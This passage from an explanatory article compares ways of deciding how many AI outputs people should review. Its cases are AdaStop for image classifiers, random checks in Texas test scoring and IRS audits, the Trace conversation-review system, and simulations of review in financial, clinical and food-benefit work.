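One way around this is to estimate the probability from the results of recent checks. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classifiers. It takes images in order of their Gini score, most doubtful first. After at least 50 checks, it stops as soon as the share of failures among the last 20 falls below c / v. An earlier paper, *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007), also weighed the cost of more labels against their expected benefit, but for training a model.

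The main test used 10,000 small photographs, of which the classifier had mislabeled 1,196. Each check cost $1, and each mislabeled photograph found was worth $20. AdaStop stopped after checking 2,348 photographs (23.5%), having found 945 of the mislabeled ones (79%). The net value was $16,552, compared with $13,920 for checking everything.

Across the other image collections and networks, AdaStop found 65% to 84% of failures with 9% to 30% of the labels. On a collection of house numbers, where only 4.5% of the outputs were wrong, checking everything would have cost about $2,900 more than it saved. AdaStop produced a net saving of about $12,900.

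Stopping early can be worthwhile, but AdaStop's way of choosing when to stop is flawed. Shen and colleagues found that every threshold they tried from 1% to 5% led to the same stopping point, which they attribute to sharp drops in the failure rate. A simpler explanation is that the share of failures among 20 checks can only be a multiple of 5%, so any threshold up to 5% means stopping after 20 checks in a row without a failure. As a result, someone who values finding a failure at $100 gets the same advice as someone who values it at $20.

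A run of 20 correct outputs is also weak evidence that few failures remain. Even if 12% of outputs are wrong, such a run turns up after about 100 checks on average. In Shen and colleagues' experiment with random order, the failure rate stayed at about 12% throughout, well above the 5% threshold. A reviewer following the cost rule would therefore check every image, but AdaStop stopped after about 110.

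The same thing seems to have happened with the Gini order. These are the results of several stopping rules on the 10,000 photographs:

| When to stop | Images checked | Failures found | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the last 20 checks is below 5% | 23.5% | 79.0% | $16,552 |
| 50 checks in a row without a failure | 32.9% | 90.1% | $18,272 |
| 100 checks in a row without a failure | 56.1% | 98.8% | $18,015 |
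| Upper confidence limit on the failure rate is below 5% | 60.3% | 99.0% | $17,647 |
| Never | 100% | 100% | $13,920 |

Waiting for 50 correct outputs in a row took about 940 more checks than AdaStop's default and found about 133 more failures. That is a failure rate of 14%, nearly three times the break-even rate. Continuing until 100 in a row were correct took about 2,300 more checks, with a failure rate of about 4.5%, slightly below the break-even rate.

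The lull in failures where AdaStop stopped was probably real, since a window of 50 checks led to the same stopping point, but it was temporary. Even a fixed plan of checking half the images did better than AdaStop, with a net value of about $18,400, although nobody could have known in advance that half was a good choice.

### What can 300 clean checks prove?

Checking the most suspicious outputs doesn't reveal how many errors remain among the others. Texas has measured the difference on its state reading and writing tests. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a computer scored 9.69 million written answers. People also scored 28.2% of them, and their scores replaced the computer's. About a tenth of all answers were picked at random for human scoring. Others went to people because the computer had low confidence in its score or because the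 answer was unusual, for example full of unrecognized words. The human scorers didn't see the computer's score.

On short answers, the computer disagreed with the final human score in 13% of the random sample and about 28% of the low-confidence sample. An agency that reviewed only the low-confidence answers would have thought the computer was about twice as unreliable as it was. Yet these answers accounted for only about 40% of all disagreements, by a rough calculation from the reported shares. Most of the rest were on answers the computer had scored with more confidence, and nobody would have known about them without the random sample.

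Some answers are hard to score, so a disagreement between the computer and a human scorer isn't always the computer's mistake. Two human scorers disagreed with each other on 15% of the short answers they both read, and they too disagreed more often on the low-confidence ones.

A sample that someone else picks can be just as misleading. In 2025, News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reported that about a third of the rescored tests received higher scores. The district chose which tests to send, so this doesn't mean a third of all scores in Texas were too low. A judge also pointed out that rescoring shows whether the computer and a person agreed, but not which was right.

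The remedy is to check some unflagged outputs at random. If a share r of them is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no error is

(1 − r)ⁿ

For r = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%. If 300 random checks find nothing, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged outputs are wrong. As a shortcut, the upper limit is about 3 / n:

| Random checks, all correct | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
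|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

In the mailbox with 9,350 unflagged messages, a 1% limit still allows for about 93 errors. If the owner had found 160 errors through the flags, the flagger's recall would be at least 160 / (160 + 93), or 63%. The true recall in that example is 80%, but the owner has no other way to set a lower bound on it.

The calculation assumes that the number of checks is chosen in advance. It doesn't apply to someone who keeps checking until they get a clean run, as AdaStop does, because a long enough search will produce one by luck. It also assumes that the checker recognizes every error. If they recognize only 80%, the limit after 300 clean checks is 1.25% instead of 1%.

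Random checks often miss rare errors. In Massachusetts, a temporary technical problem led an AI system to give wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 student essays, or 0.19%, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). A random check of 300 essays would have had a 57% chance of finding none of the wrong scores. Reviewers would have had to check about 1,600 essays for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

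### Paying for an estimate

Random checks of unflagged outputs tell the owner whether the flags can be trusted. The formula p × v leaves out the value of that information, so under the cost rule most of these checks are a waste. In the mailbox, 300 of them would cost $300 and find one or two errors worth $20 each.

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has to make this trade-off every year. It audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to report, and it separately audits suspicious returns to collect the money. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used past random audits to simulate what would happen if one set of 600 audits a year had to do both jobs:

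| How the simulation chose returns | Unreported tax found | Average bias of the estimate | Typical variation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predicted amount, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Random, but favoring high-risk groups | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

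Auditing only the most suspicious tax returns found more than three times as much money as auditing at random, but it gave a badly biased estimate. Using a model to predict results for the unaudited returns did not remove the bias, because the model had learned mostly from suspicious ones. Replacing a tenth of the audits with random ones cut the bias by more than half and reduced the money found by about 5%.

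The third method samples at random within risk groups and weights the results, much like the mailbox estimate from two confidence groups. Its estimates are unbiased but vary the most. Henderson and colleagues say that public agencies often need an unbiased method anyway. For someone deciding whether to trust a mail sorter, a slightly biased estimate that varies less may be more useful.

Checks can also burden the people being checked. In the simulation, 53% of random audits found less than $200 of unreported tax, compared with 37% of targeted audits.

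### Ten cents a turn

Companies were using risk to decide what people should review first well before the current language models. Beaver and Mueen (2020), in *Automated Conversation Review to Surface Virtual Assistant Misunderstandings*, describe Trace, a system their company had used for over three years on the customer-service assistants it built. Trace looks for signs that an assistant misunderstood someone, such as a customer rewording the question, swearing or asking for a human. It combines these signs into a risk score, and reviewers start with the riskiest messages. As reviewers vote on whether the assistant understood each message, Trace gives more weight to the signs that turn out to predict mistakes.

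Most of these signs come from the customer's behavior, so Trace depends less on the assistant's own confidence. Beaver and Mueen object that reviewers who rely on confidence scores are trusting the system they are supposed to evaluate. The signs can reveal a mistake even when the assistant is confident, but only if the customer reacts to it.

The hardest case was a telecommunications company's assistant, which handled 1.8 million customer messages a month and misunderstood about 14% of them. It misunderstood 28% of the riskiest 5%, so reviewers who focused on those could find the same number of mistakes by reading half as many messages. At ten cents per message, this cut the cost of finding one mistake from about 70 cents to 36 cents.

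Even so, reviewing the riskiest 5% would find only about a tenth of the assistant's roughly 258,000 monthly misunderstandings. If catching one were worth more than 70 cents, it would pay to review every message, even in random order. The cost rule can show when a budget, such as this 5% limit, is too small. But one repair to the assistant can prevent thousands of similar mistakes, so its developers don't need to see them all. Trace groups the mistakes by the type of request the assistant thought it had received and shows how often each type comes up, so developers can fix the most common problems first.

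On simpler assistants, Trace's votes were about as accurate as an average reviewer's, and the company stopped using human reviewers except for occasional batches to keep the system tuned. Beaver and Mueen estimate that Trace saved about $1.5 million a year across more than 40 assistants compared with reviewing random samples.

### Half the output still needs a reader

Recent tests of language models measure how much people must review to keep errors within a limit that an organization can accept. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four models on six kinds of financial document work, such as extracting fees from fund documents. Uncaught errors could make up no more than 1% of the output. A simulated reviewer started with the answers in which the model stated the least confidence.

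| What the model had to do | Share people must review | Setups that stayed within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only answer | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Cite sources and state its confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Also check and correct its own answers | 44% | 16 of 20 |

When a model doesn't state its confidence, reviewers have no basis for skipping any of its answers. Skipping the answers with high stated confidence halved the review work, even though confidence only weakly indicated which answers were wrong. In three of the 20 setups, this left too many errors.

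Ahuja chose the confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Choosing and testing the threshold on the same cases makes the amount of review needed look smaller. Ahuja reports a 2.7-fold difference, but that figure comes from the models that stated no confidence. For the models that cited sources and stated their confidence, using the same cases lowered the review share only from 49% to 40%.

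Two models with nearly the same accuracy can require very different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To raise accuracy to 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. When a model's confidence better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, reviewers can check fewer cases, even if the model itself is no more accurate.

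Both shares are high for a gain of three or four percentage points, partly because the review policy had to exceed the target by some margin to pass a statistical test on new cases.

People can also decide, before a system goes into use, which kinds of answer it may release without review. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), experts set these limits by judging a sample of answers. On new cases the system released 25% of its answers, and 1.2% of those were wrong. Another rule used no expert judgments and instead required five scores in a row of at least 0.95 from an AI verifier. Its error rate was 5.7%, above the 5% target.

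### When the reviewer dismisses a real error

Chohlas-Wood's simulation of US food benefits examines the effect of reviewers' mistakes, which is barely covered by the results above, by varying the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct. It covers 26 states and the District of Columbia, all of which start with a payment error rate of at least 6%, the level at which they must pay part of the benefits themselves.

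It compares three ways of choosing what to review. With AI flags alone, reviewers check only the specific discrepancies a language model found in the documents. With risk scores alone, they search the cases most likely to contain an error. In the combined version, they check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

AI flags alone bring 19 of the 27 places below 6%, risk scores alone bring 25, and the two together bring 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both succeed, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. Checking a flag takes five minutes and costs the state $2.50, while searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and finds its errors only half the time.

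Those are assumptions, and the data did not come from any state's AI system. If searches succeeded 80% of the time instead of 50%, risk scores would cost only 2.8 times as much as the combination. The result for AI flags alone ranges from 14 places to all 27, and depends heavily on which errors a language model can detect in the documents.

The next table shows what happens when the AI or the reviewers do better or worse than the 80% that the main simulation assumes for each. The third column multiplies the first two:

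| Detectable errors that the AI flags | Flagged errors that reviewers correct | Detectable errors corrected through flags | Places below 6%, flags alone | Places below 6%, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 19 | 26 |
| 60% | 80% | 48% | 17 | 25 |
| 80% | 60% | 48% | 17 | 24 |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 21 | 27 |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 21 | 27 |

With flags alone, improving the reviewers helps exactly as much as improving the AI. Making either one perfect raises the share of detectable errors that get corrected from 64% to 80%.

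In the combined version, a reviewer's mistake does slightly more harm than a missing flag. If the AI misses the only error in a case, the case may have no flags, so a reviewer can still find the error in the later search. If a reviewer dismisses a correct flag, nobody looks at the case again, because the simulation skips cases that had flags. An alternative version that also lets reviewers search the unflagged parts of those cases brings all 27 places below 6% but usually costs more.

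The 6% threshold also changes when it makes sense to stop. Under the cost rule, each correction has its own value. But a state saves nothing on this charge from corrections that leave its error rate at 7%, while the one that brings the rate below 6% can save it hundreds of millions of dollars. Further review doesn't reduce the charge any more, although households would still benefit from getting the right amount.
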